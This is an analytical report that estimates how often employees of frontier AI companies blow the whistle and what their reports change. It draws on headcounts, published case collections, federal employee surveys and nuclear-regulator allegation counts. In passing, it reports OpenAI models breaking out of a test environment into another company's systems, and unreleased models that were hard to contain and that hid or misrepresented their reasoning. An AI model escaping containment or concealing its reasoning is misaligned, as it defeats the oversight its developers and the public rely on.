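# Predicting whistleblowing uptake and impact among frontier AI employees

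## What is being predicted, and about whom

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it, inside or outside the organisation. At an AI company, an insider is a current or former employee or contractor who knows things about the company's models or conduct that the public does not. This report covers frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

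Outsiders have few other ways to check what these companies do. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told the state's governor that the public has too little information about how developers acquire data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release. They called whistleblower protections one of the key ways to close that gap. A legislator weighing such protections, or an agency staffing an office to receive tips, would want to know roughly how many tips to expect and what they are likely to change.

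Uptake and impact are separate quantities. Uptake is the number of insiders who report in a given period, or the share who report among those who saw something reportable. Impact is a change in conduct, enforcement or law that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the report. A forecast of either normally starts from a base rate, which is how often the event happened in a comparable group, and then adjusts it.

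### Five acts that go by one name

Suppose an engineer learns that managers have suppressed a worrying test result. The engineer could report it through an internal channel, such as the legal team, the hotline or the board. External channels include a regulator, who may have the power to investigate, and a journalist, who can publish the result but cannot compel anyone to act. The engineer could also resign publicly and explain why, or sign an open letter.

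Resignation statements and open letters can be hard to classify. A resignation statement that reveals a specific non-public fact is whistleblowing. Open criticism or warning that reveals no such fact is public dissent, as when a departing engineer says only that the company is moving too fast. Most open letters are also public dissent, including the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, whose signers asked for safer ways to raise concerns about AI.

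thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* describes a larger letter from July 2026, in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. By Andrew Trask's tally, which thezvi reproduces, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares would be a badly misleading base rate for whistleblowing, because the signers disclosed no hidden fact, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic were agreeing with their employer.

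Employees can speak to a journalist without blowing the whistle. Two Google DeepMind employees spoke anonymously to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, about a union drive at the London office. The organisers want staff to be able to refuse certain military and surveillance work. This is collective dissent, but it would become whistleblowing if one of the two employees handed over evidence of a particular contract that the company had concealed.

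The acts also differ in how visible they are to outsiders. Open letters and public resignations are meant to be seen. Internal reports usually leave no public trace, and an agency that keeps its informants' identities secret may release only totals, or nothing. A tally built from news stories will therefore overrepresent dissent relative to reports.

Counting reports as if they were people can also overstate the number of whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Half of these people made their first report to an external party, and over 80% made their last report to one. The same person may therefore appear in a company's internal log, then in a regulator's file and finally in a newspaper, and a forecaster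 who adds up the three sources will count one whistleblower as three.

### One incident, five forecasts

Suppose a company has 6,000 staff. Forty of them know that testers found a dangerous ability in a new model and that managers left the finding out of the published safety document. Each of the forty has a 25% chance of reporting this internally within a year, and a far smaller chance of doing anything else about it. Someone also circulates a general letter calling for stricter testing, and 5% of all staff sign it.

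| Act | People in a position to do it | Chance per person | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | 40 | 25% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Report to a regulator | 40 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Disclosure to a journalist | 40 | 0.3% | 0.12 | 11% |
| Public resignation with reasons | 40 | 0.2% | 0.08 | 8% |
| Signed open letter | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | near certain |

For the acts open to the forty, the last column is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per person and n is the number of people. This assumes that the forty decide independently, but colleagues who share an office do not. If they tend to act together or stay silent together, the expected number of reports stays the same but the chance of at least one falls.

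The answer to "Will employees speak up about this?" could therefore be anywhere from 8% to near certainty. The 300 signers could sign without having heard of the omitted finding. The internal report is the most likely event in the table, but an outside forecaster could never check that prediction because nobody outside the company would learn of the report. A usable question has to name the act, the group, the period and the evidence that will count as an answer.

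### How many people work at these companies

Good headcounts are scarce. The firmest is for Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). For OpenAI, Tetley (2026) relayed a Financial Times report from March that the company had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If its headcount grew linearly, OpenAI would have had about 6,100 people in late July and would have about 7,700 in early December.

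These headcounts can be checked against Trask's tally, which uses LinkedIn counts from 28 July as its denominators. LinkedIn showed 5,567 people at Anthropic, about 5% more than Cameron's figure for two months later. It showed 10,473 at OpenAI, about 70% more than the straight-line estimate. Either OpenAI hired much faster than it had planned, or LinkedIn's count includes many contractors, former staff and people with out-of-date profiles. The second explanation seems more likely, but it is a guess, and a working figure of 7,500 for OpenAI could be much too low.

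Google DeepMind's LinkedIn count was 10,219. Reducing it by the same margins gives a range of roughly 6,000 to 9,700. According to Steinhorn, about 1,200 of these people work in London. Trask's statistics leave out Meta and xAI. Both are hard to count separately because Meta's AI staff belong to a far larger company and xAI is now part of SpaceX.

| Company | Reported headcount | LinkedIn, 28 July 2026 | Working figure, December 2026 |
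|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 (September 2026) | 5,567 | 5,500 |
| OpenAI | 4,500 (March 2026); 8,000 planned for year-end | 10,473 | 7,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,200 in London only | 10,219 | 6,000–9,700 |
| Meta's AI staff and xAI | – | – | 2,000–6,000 together (a guess) |

That makes 21,000 to 29,000 employees in all, before adding contractors and former staff, who are insiders too.

Rapid growth complicates any reporting rate calculated from past data. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), so more than 80% of its present staff must have joined in the following 21 months. A rate of past reports per employee should therefore be calculated using person-years, the total time employees worked there. If headcount grew steadily from 1,000 to today's 5,300, those 21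 months contain about 5,500 person-years. Multiplying today's headcount by the same period gives about 9,300, which would make the reporting rate 40% too low.

### How many of them see anything reportable

Most employees of a frontier AI company work in sales, design, recruiting or product engineering, and will never see an unpublished safety test. A forecast depends most on the employees who know about evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), incidents, security or release decisions.

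The responsibility team at Google DeepMind, whose work includes identifying risks in new models, gives a minimum size for this group. It had roughly 90 people, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), or between 0.9% and 1.5% of the company on the headcounts above. The full group is larger because many others see the same material in their work.

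For a company of 7,000, a reasonable estimate might start with those 90 and add 100 to 200 safety researchers, 50 to 150 people in security and incident response, and 150 to 400 engineers who train models and run the tests. Another 50 to 100 executives, lawyers, and policy and communications staff would take part in release decisions. The total is 440 to 940 people, or about 6% to 13% of staff. Across the industry, that suggests a pool of 1,300 to 3,700. Only the figure of 90 comes from reporting. The rest are judgements, so a forecaster who knows one company better should replace them.

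The pool probably grows more slowly than headcount when a company is hiring mainly for sales and products, so a doubling of staff does not justify doubling the forecast. Counting by organisational unit can also leave out relevant people. For example, a count of "DeepMind employees" would omit some of the people whose job is to find risks once Google moves the 90-person team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, as it planned to do in early September 2026. DIGITIMES said the change had raised internal concerns about the team's independence.

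For any single incident the informed group is much smaller than the pool, often a few dozen people or fewer.

### From seeing something to getting something done

A reportable event leads to a result only after six steps. An insider must observe the event, judge it serious, know a channel for reporting it, expect reporting to be worthwhile, and report it. The recipient must then act. The forecast is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

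Suppose that 100 insiders observe something reportable in a year. Half judge it serious, 60% of those know where to take it, 10% of those think reporting is worthwhile, and 70% of those go through with it. That gives 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about two reports. If recipients act on 30% of reports, they act on about 0.6 reports that year. This figure is an upper limit on impact, since some of the changes would have happened anyway.

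A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so one unlikely step limits the whole chain. In this example, training that taught every employee about every channel would raise the number of reports from two to three and a half, the most that any work on channels could achieve. Raising the share who think reporting is worthwhile from 10% to 30% would triple the number of reports. If no recipient had the power to act, the impact would be zero regardless of how many people reported.

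The steps also affect one another. In Beri and Baker's cases, fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each affected between 40% and 80% of the whistleblowers. (Retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, lawsuits, loss of equity and any other harm imposed on someone for reporting.) An insider who expects the recipient to do nothing has less reason to risk retaliation, so a weak regulator reduces the number of reports as well as their effect.

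At least 67% of the people in the sample first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but up to a third may have taken longer. A one-year forecast will therefore leave out some reports of what insiders are learning now and include some reports of what they learned earlier.

Beri and Baker's data cannot supply the probabilities, because everyone in the sample reported, and did so successfully enough to be listed as a notable whistleblower. The sample omits colleagues who saw the same thing and kept quiet, and they make up most of the denominator. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by noting what they could find about silent colleagues, but judged that material too sparse to release. Their figures are useful for learning what whistleblowers go through, but much less useful for estimating how many there will be.

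### When a finding from elsewhere applies

The AI industry has had so few whistleblowing cases that most of the numbers in a forecast have to come from other workplaces, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies. Three questions help to decide whether a finding from those workplaces applies to AI staff.

*Is the wrongdoing of the same kind?* The kind of wrongdoing affects whether people notice a problem and judge it serious. Fraud was the most common wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample, at 23%, followed by safety violations at 20%. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Fraud is plainly illegal, but an AI researcher may have only an ambiguous test result and a private opinion that the company should have delayed a release, with no rule that clearly forbids what it did. A reporting rate for fraud probably overstates how often researchers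 would report in that situation, though it may be a good guide when an AI company lies to its investors.

*Are the risks of reporting similar?* Whistleblowers may risk their money, career, immigration status and friendships, as well as being identified. The median organisation in the sample had about 38,000 employees, several times as many as any company with a reliable headcount above. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The share may well be lower among whistleblowers in general, because a dramatic punishment helps make a case famous.

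*Does a recipient with similar powers exist?* The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, can fine companies and pay 10% to 30% of the sanction to the person whose tip led to it. Its whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker propose an AI office with similar features. Where no such office exists, the number of tips the Commission receives is a poor guide to how many AI staff will send, and the share of its tips that lead to enforcement is a worse guide to the share of theirs that will.

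A finding can still be useful if the answer to one of these questions is "no", because the direction of an effect often holds for AI staff even when its size does not. For example, if finance workers report more when they can do so anonymously, AI staff probably will too, but a forecaster should widen the range around the finance figure. If three answers are "no", the forecaster has good reason to leave the figure out.

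## Cases at AI companies so far

Cases at AI companies are the natural source of a first base rate because they don't require extrapolating from another industry. To turn news stories into a count, a forecaster can list each disclosure in its own row and record the company, the date, the channel, the minimum and maximum number of insiders who could have taken part, whether they still worked there, and the non-public fact they revealed. If they revealed no non-public fact, the row should be classed as public dissent.

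### OpenAI in 2024

The first large cluster of cases came from OpenAI's safety staff. William Saunders left in February 2024 after three years at the company. He had been on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety, announced his resignation in April. In May, co-founder Ilya Sutskever quit, followed by Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, and a handful of other safety staff. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the company had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, for leaking.

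Departures are easy to observe, but leaving a company is not in itself a disclosure. Of these people, Kokotajlo has the strongest case for being listed as a whistleblower, because in May he revealed that he had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. Aschenbrenner's listing would have to be marked as uncertain, because it is unclear whether his alleged leak concerned a danger.

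On 4 June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It had 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five still worked at the companies, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Six of the eight former employees gave their names.

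The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that people have already earned;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

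They accepted that insiders should try the anonymous route first, once one existed.

All of this is public dissent. The signatories said confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details, which may well be true, but we can only count what they disclosed. Platformer found one specific complaint in that day's press coverage, Kokotajlo's claim that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

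A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's non-disclosure agreements. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers, includes the complaint. It doesn't give the number of complainants, and some of them may also have signed the letter. A careful count for OpenAI in 2024 would therefore include two or three disclosures (the exit terms, the complaint and perhaps the Bing allegation), alongside 13 signatures and a longer list of resignations.

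### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

In April 2026 the same organisation announced a collection that makes a more systematic count possible. According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, its researchers looked for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. They published 22 that involved AI safety risks or concerns at frontier AI companies. They worked from public information and asked the whistleblowers to review the drafts, though not everyone replied. They did not contact the companies. More cases are to follow, so the total will change even without new whistleblowing.

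Six of the 22 cases involve named people. Jack Poulson left Google in 2018 over a censored search engine for China, and Timnit Gebru lost her job there in 2020 in a dispute over research on the risks of language models. Frances Haugen took documents about social media algorithms out of Facebook. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, and Shane Jones reported violent output from Microsoft's image generator. The sixth case covers both Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter. Only that case and Gebru's concern frontier AI work at a company this report covers, which gives a base rate of two named whistleblower cases in about seven years.

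The other 16 cases are anonymous disclosures through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes them as the safety-related part of "30 selected anonymous cases", so a forecast of reports of any kind of wrongdoing should start closer to 30. AIWI counts six of the 16 for OpenAI and five for xAI, but its case list has seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. The list also has two for Meta, one for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind.

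In AIWI's collection, anonymous disclosures from one year outnumber named cases from nearly a decade. This is weak evidence of a rising trend because the collection covers anonymous cases for only that year. Nobody has made a comparable count for 2023 or 2024.

The 16 cases are also mixed, so the table sorts them by whether a company insider revealed a specific non-public fact about wrongdoing or danger. The source descriptions are AIWI's, and the last column is a judgement that another forecaster might make differently.

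| Subject of the disclosure | Company | Sources | Whistleblowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing cut from months to days | OpenAI | 8 people familiar with the testing | Yes |
| Research on AI's economic harms held back | OpenAI | 4 people familiar with the matter | Yes |
| Rules that allowed "sensual" chats with children | Meta | 1 employee | Yes |
| Benchmark results from a specially tuned model | Meta | Engineers | Yes |
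| Requests for child sexual abuse material, with no reports to authorities | xAI | 30 or more current and former annotation workers | Yes |
| Safety staff's warnings about sexual images | xAI | More than half a dozen former staff of X and xAI | Yes |
| Changes to the Grok chatbot's instructions | xAI | Employees | Yes |
| A custom ChatGPT used to trace leaks | OpenAI | 1 person familiar with the matter | Doubtful |
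| Delays to the Stargate data centres | OpenAI | 3 people involved in the project | Doubtful |
| Closure of the Mission Alignment team | OpenAI | Insiders | Doubtful |
| The chief executive's alleged lies to the board | OpenAI | Over 250 interviews by one reporter | Doubtful |
| Founders' departures and internal disorder | xAI | Current and former staff | Doubtful |
| The Pentagon's pressure to lift military limits | Anthropic | 6 people, including officials | Doubtful |
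| Subpoenas to nonprofit critics | OpenAI | Nonprofit leaders, one named employee, others unnamed | No |
| A $200 million Pentagon contract | xAI | A former Pentagon official and defence analysts | No |
| Alleged use of Grok to monitor federal workers | xAI | Nearly 20 people, including federal employees | No |

The count excludes the two disclosures about xAI's government work because the people who spoke knew about it from the government side. It also excludes OpenAI's subpoenas, because the nonprofits that received them could describe them without an insider's help, and the OpenAI employee who criticised them did so openly, which is public dissent. In the doubtful cases, the sources may not have worked for the company or the news may have been ordinary business trouble. This gives a strict count of seven and a generous count of 13.

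Four of the 16 cases date from February 2026, about three times what an even spread over the year would give. February was a busy month for such news, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a single week. But it was also the last month before AIWI's March update, and compilers find recent stories more easily than old ones. If that explains the cluster, the collection is missing cases from early 2025.

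### A letter that the boss signed

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, has the most signatories of any recorded case. A copy of the first-day signatory list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 five days later in *Open letters about AI development*.

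Signing the letter committed people to very little, since it did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagreed about the idea of pacing the research. One Google researcher thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seemed better than a panicked response to a crisis.

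Whether someone signs a letter depends on whether they agree with it and on what might happen to them if they sign. At Anthropic the risk was close to zero, since the chief executive and several co-founders had signed. The signatures of the 9.8% of staff who joined them are good evidence of how many people there worry about the pace of AI, but almost no evidence of what those people would do if management wanted them to keep quiet, as it usually does with whistleblowers.

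OpenAI's signatories were in a similar position. The company endorsed the letter, its chief scientist signed it, and the day after publication chief executive Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

An earlier statement gives a rough idea of how much management's approval matters. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists signatures from six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind. None of the signatories at Anthropic or OpenAI were corporate leaders. Assuming Anthropic's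 headcount grew linearly, it had about 3,000 employees then, so roughly 0.2% of them signed, a fiftieth of the later share.

Management's approval can't explain the whole difference. A prohibition is a much stronger demand than a request for tools, and in the nine months between the two texts, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Still, 0.2% is a better starting point than 9.8% for forecasting how many people will act without their employer's approval. As far as is known, most of those six people also revealed nothing secret.

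On the letter's first day, 24% of the signatories withheld their names, compared with four of the five current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter. Five people are too few for a reliable percentage, but such a large difference is also consistent with signing having felt safer in 2026.

The 1.9% signing share that thezvi reproduces for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because the signatories include other Google staff, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, while the denominator is only DeepMind's headcount. Adding up the signatories of each letter would also count some dissenters twice. Nanda signed both the 2024 and the 2026 letter, as did Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI and later joined Anthropic.

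### Autumn 2026

By the autumn, some employees were dissenting without their managers' support. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of senior researchers who openly challenged company strategy. It also reports that several Anthropic employees endorsed criticisms made by Jacob Coxon, a colleague who resigned in September. These endorsements took more courage than signing in July. They count as public dissent unless someone can identify a specific hidden fact they revealed.

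On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a case that is very hard to classify. The company said they had handled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026).

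The researchers were whistleblowers if they told that organisation about a danger so that it could act, but not if they shared material to speed up joint research. It isn't clear from the public facts which they did, so the row should read "zero to three insiders" until better evidence appears. A forecaster who leaves such rows out will undercount whistleblowers, but always including them would count every accusation of leaking as a whistleblower report.

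In the most recent case, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI, some inside the companies and some outside. They described unreleased models that were hard to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) counted the outside sources as staff, describing the whole group as "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees".

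Mills attributes some complaints to "multiple" company employees, so the number of insiders is at least two and could be 24 or more. If 24 people spoke and all were current employees, they would be under 0.2% of the 13,000 to 16,000 people at the two companies. The report counts as one case of whistleblowing because the sources described test results that the public had not seen. Leaders at both companies had already warned publicly that AI was advancing too fast, so the sources were defying their employers less than it may seem.

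Adding these autumn events to AIWI's 16 cases would be a mistake. AIWI set out to find every case of a certain kind, whereas the autumn events are included here because they made headlines. Properly extending AIWI's record would mean repeating its search for the months since February 2026 and applying the same rules to the results.

### From cases to a rate

In July 2026, LinkedIn showed 26,259 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Simply dividing the 16 anonymous cases by that number gives 0.6 cases per 1,000 staff a year. By that month, 1,095 people from those companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier". That is 42 per 1,000 staff, about 68 times the rate of anonymous cases.

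The first problem with the rate of 0.6 per 1,000 is that its numerator and denominator cover different companies. The LinkedIn total excludes Meta and xAI, but those two companies account for eight of the 16 cases and five of the seven that clearly qualify as whistleblowing. Counting only the eight cases at the three companies in the LinkedIn total lowers the rate to 0.3 per 1,000, and counting only the two of those that clearly qualify lowers it to 0.08.

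The cases and the headcounts also come from different dates. The cases run from March 2025 to February 2026, when the companies were smaller. Anthropic would have had about 2,600 staff in the middle of that period, assuming steady growth. OpenAI might have had 3,000 to 4,000, since it had about 4,500 in March 2026, and Google DeepMind 6,000 to 8,000. Adding the earlier guess of 2,000 to 6,000 for Meta's AI staff and xAI combined gives a total of roughly 14,000 to 21,000. The range should be wide because only the Anthropic figure is based on two reported headcounts.

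Finally, a single case can involve many people. More than 30 annotation workers, who labelled and reviewed the chatbot's conversations, spoke about child abuse material at xAI, while a single employee disclosed Meta's chatbot rules. The seven clear cases had at least 54 sources, counting the lowest number consistent with each description, and two wherever AIWI says only "employees" or "engineers". This assumes that nobody spoke to reporters in two of the cases and that all the people "familiar with" a matter were insiders.

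| What is counted | Number | Staff | Per 1,000 staff a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 anonymous cases, simplest version | 16 | 26,259 | 0.6 |
| All 16, with staff numbers from the time | 16 | 14,000–21,000 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Clear and doubtful cases | 13 | 14,000–21,000 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Clear cases only | 7 | 14,000–21,000 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Sources in the clear cases | at least 54 | 14,000–21,000 | 2.6–3.9 |
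| The same without xAI's annotation workers | at least 24 | 14,000–21,000 | 1.1–1.7 |

The original figure of 0.6 is acceptable for cases, but mostly by luck. Its numerator includes things that are not whistleblowing, which makes it too high, and its denominator is too large for the period, which makes it too low. How far these errors offset each other depends on which cases one accepts. For people, the figure is too low by a factor of at least two, and perhaps six. Anyone who uses a rate from this table should therefore state whether they are forecasting disclosures or people.

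Chance adds more uncertainty. If disclosures arrived independently and at a constant rate, seven in one year would be compatible with a long-run average of about three to 14 a year. But one story often encourages other people to talk to the same reporter, so the true range is wider.

Rates also differ widely between companies. Meta and xAI together had five clear cases among perhaps 2,000 to 6,000 people, or 0.8 to 2.5 per 1,000. The other three companies had two among 12,000 to 15,000, or about 0.15 per 1,000. Staff at Meta and xAI may have been more willing to talk or had more to talk about, or reporters may have tried harder there. We can't tell which of these explanations apply, because nobody knows how many people at each company saw something reportable and kept quiet. The industry average would probably be too high a forecast for Anthropic, but one year without a clear case is not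 enough evidence to put its rate near zero.

The earlier estimate of who is in a position to report would have missed the annotation workers, the largest group of sources in AIWI's full set of clear cases. People who review what users ask a chatbot to do can see serious harm without reading a safety evaluation, and many such workers at AI companies are contractors who may not appear in a headcount. Any estimate of how many people could report harms to users has to include them.

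All these rates concern disclosures that reached the press. AIWI found the 16 anonymous cases through press coverage, and the 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission is a rare example of a report to a regulator that became public. There must also be many more internal reports than the press stories suggest. Safety staff at X and xAI had "repeatedly warned management" before former employees took documents to the Washington Post, and four of the six named cases on AIWI's list began with an internal report. An empty row for regulators or internal hotlines therefore means only that no such report has become public.

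## Reporting rates in other industries

Other workplaces have better records than the AI industry of how often insiders report wrongdoing to a manager or regulator. The US government has surveyed its own employees about what wrongdoing they saw and whom they told, and some regulators count the reports they receive from workers.

Many bad comparisons of reporting rates come from ignoring the denominator. Researchers have divided by all employees, by employees who saw wrongdoing, and by frauds that eventually came to light. These produce very different percentages, and only the first two help estimate how likely a person is to report.

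### How many witnesses tell someone

The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares surveys of US federal employees from 1992 and 2010. The Board hears appeals from federal employees, including those who say their agency punished them for whistleblowing. In 2010 it sent its questionnaire to 71,970 people in 24 departments and agencies, and 58% replied. It asked whether they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the previous 12 months. The share who said yes fell from 17.7% in 1992 to 11.1% in 2010.

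Of the 2010 witnesses, 35% had not reported what they saw. The other 65% had told someone, but some of them may not have blown the whistle, because relatives, friends and co-workers counted as recipients. A third of the witnesses told their immediate supervisor, so the share who told someone with authority lies between 33% and 65%. A reasonable guess is 40% to 50%, since some people will have bypassed their supervisor.

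| Recipient, 2010 | Share of witnesses | Per 1,000 employees a year |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate supervisor | 33.4% | 37 |
| Higher-level supervisor | 19.9% | 22 |
| Higher-level agency official | 8.6% | 10 |
| Union representative | 7.2% | 8 |
| The agency's inspector general (an internal watchdog) | 5.1% | 6 |
| Congress | 1.8% | 2 |
| Law enforcement | 1.5% | 1.7 |
| Office of Special Counsel (the federal whistleblower agency) | 1.1% | 1.2 |
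| News media | 0.6% | 0.7 |

The last column multiplies each share by the 11.1% who saw something. Respondents could name several recipients, so the rows overlap.

Only 1.8% to 6.2% of witnesses reported wrongdoing to Congress, law enforcement, the Special Counsel, the media, Congress's auditors or outside advocacy groups. The higher figure assumes that nobody reported to more than one of these. The range is equivalent to about two to seven people per 1,000 employees a year, and excludes reports to unions and to recipients that the Board grouped as "other".

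For comparison with the media row, the seven clear press disclosures from AI companies in one year involved at least 2.6 to 3.9 sources per 1,000 staff, or 1.1 to 1.7 without xAI's annotation workers. AI insiders therefore seem to talk to journalists about two to six times as often as federal employees did. Reporters pursue AI companies harder than they pursue most agencies, and AI staff may have fewer official recipients to turn to. But the federal figure comes from only about 28 respondents, and the rate in the 1992 survey is half as high, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

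A larger problem is that 58% of the federal employees who witnessed wrongdoing named some form of waste, usually a badly managed programme, as the most serious activity they had observed. Only 4.6% of witnesses, or about five in every 1,000 of all employees, named a danger to public health or safety. The 65% who told someone are therefore mostly people who saw money being misspent. People might report a danger more readily than waste, but an AI researcher with an ambiguous test result may also be less sure that anything is wrong.

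Older results show lower reporting rates. According to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the Board found in 1983 that 69% of employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it. Their most common reason, which 53% gave, was that nothing would be done. The reporting rate rose from 31% in 1983 to 60% in 1992. This rise may be real, but a change in what counted as a report could explain much of it. A forecaster could cautiously assume that 30% to 50% of witnesses report internally.

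If this range held in the earlier example, where forty employees know that managers left a dangerous finding out of a safety document, there would be 12 to 20 internal reports, compared with the ten assumed there. The example also gave each person a 0.5% chance of going to a regulator. In the federal survey, 1.1% of witnesses went to the Special Counsel and 5.1% to an inspector general, so 0.5% may be too low for a company whose staff have a similarly well-known place to report.

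### Reports to an expert regulator

Nuclear power is the closest comparison for technical staff who take safety concerns to a regulator that understands them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the country's reactors. It records any unverified claim that a regulated activity is improper or inadequate as an "allegation".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. That total is unsuitable for calculating a reporting rate because it includes allegations from private citizens, suspicions raised by the Commission's own inspectors, and cases in which a company notified the Commission of possible misconduct by its staff.

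The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps a narrower count of allegations from "onsite sources": current and former employees, contractors, and anonymous senders, who it assumes work at the site. This category is close to the definition of an insider at an AI company. The counts for operating reactors in its *Reactor Allegations From Onsite Sources by CY Received* add up to 159 allegations in 2024 and 133 in 2025.

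About 57,900 people worked in US nuclear power generation in 2024. The Department of Energy's *President Trump’s Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* puts the next year's growth at 2,300, which makes about 60,200. The rates are then:

- 2024: 159 ÷ 57,900 = 2.7 allegations per 1,000 workers
- 2025: 133 ÷ 60,200 = 2.2 allegations per 1,000 workers

The rate is still 2.7 allegations per 1,000 workers when the count includes fuel plants and closed reactors. That brings the 2024 total to 186 allegations, and the Department of Energy counted 67,900 workers across nuclear fuels and power generation that year.

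These figures are rates of allegations. The number of people who made them could be higher or lower, because a worker can send several allegations or join others in a single one. The workforce totals may also leave out some of the temporary contractors who arrive when a reactor shuts down for refuelling, which would make the rates too high.

Rates also vary greatly between sites. The median operating site had three allegations in 2024. Saint Lucie, a plant in Florida, had 20 that year, compared with four in 2023 and two in 2025. When the Commission decides which plants need a closer look, it groups sites with two reactors, such as Saint Lucie, with sites of 800 to 1,000 people. If Saint Lucie had that many workers, its 2024 rate was 20 to 25 allegations per 1,000, seven to nine times the national rate.

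The Commission investigated the jump. Its inspectors spoke to 12 people in engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, who said they felt free to raise concerns, although most were hesitant to use the plant's employee concerns programme. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up the chain of command.

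A surge of reports to a regulator can mean that an internal channel has failed, perhaps in a single department, even if the plant has not become more dangerous. The Commission treats a high count from onsite sources as a possible sign that workers are afraid to speak up internally. A forecaster should expect the same at an AI company. If managers start punishing people who raise concerns, reports to outsiders may rise while the total number of reports falls.

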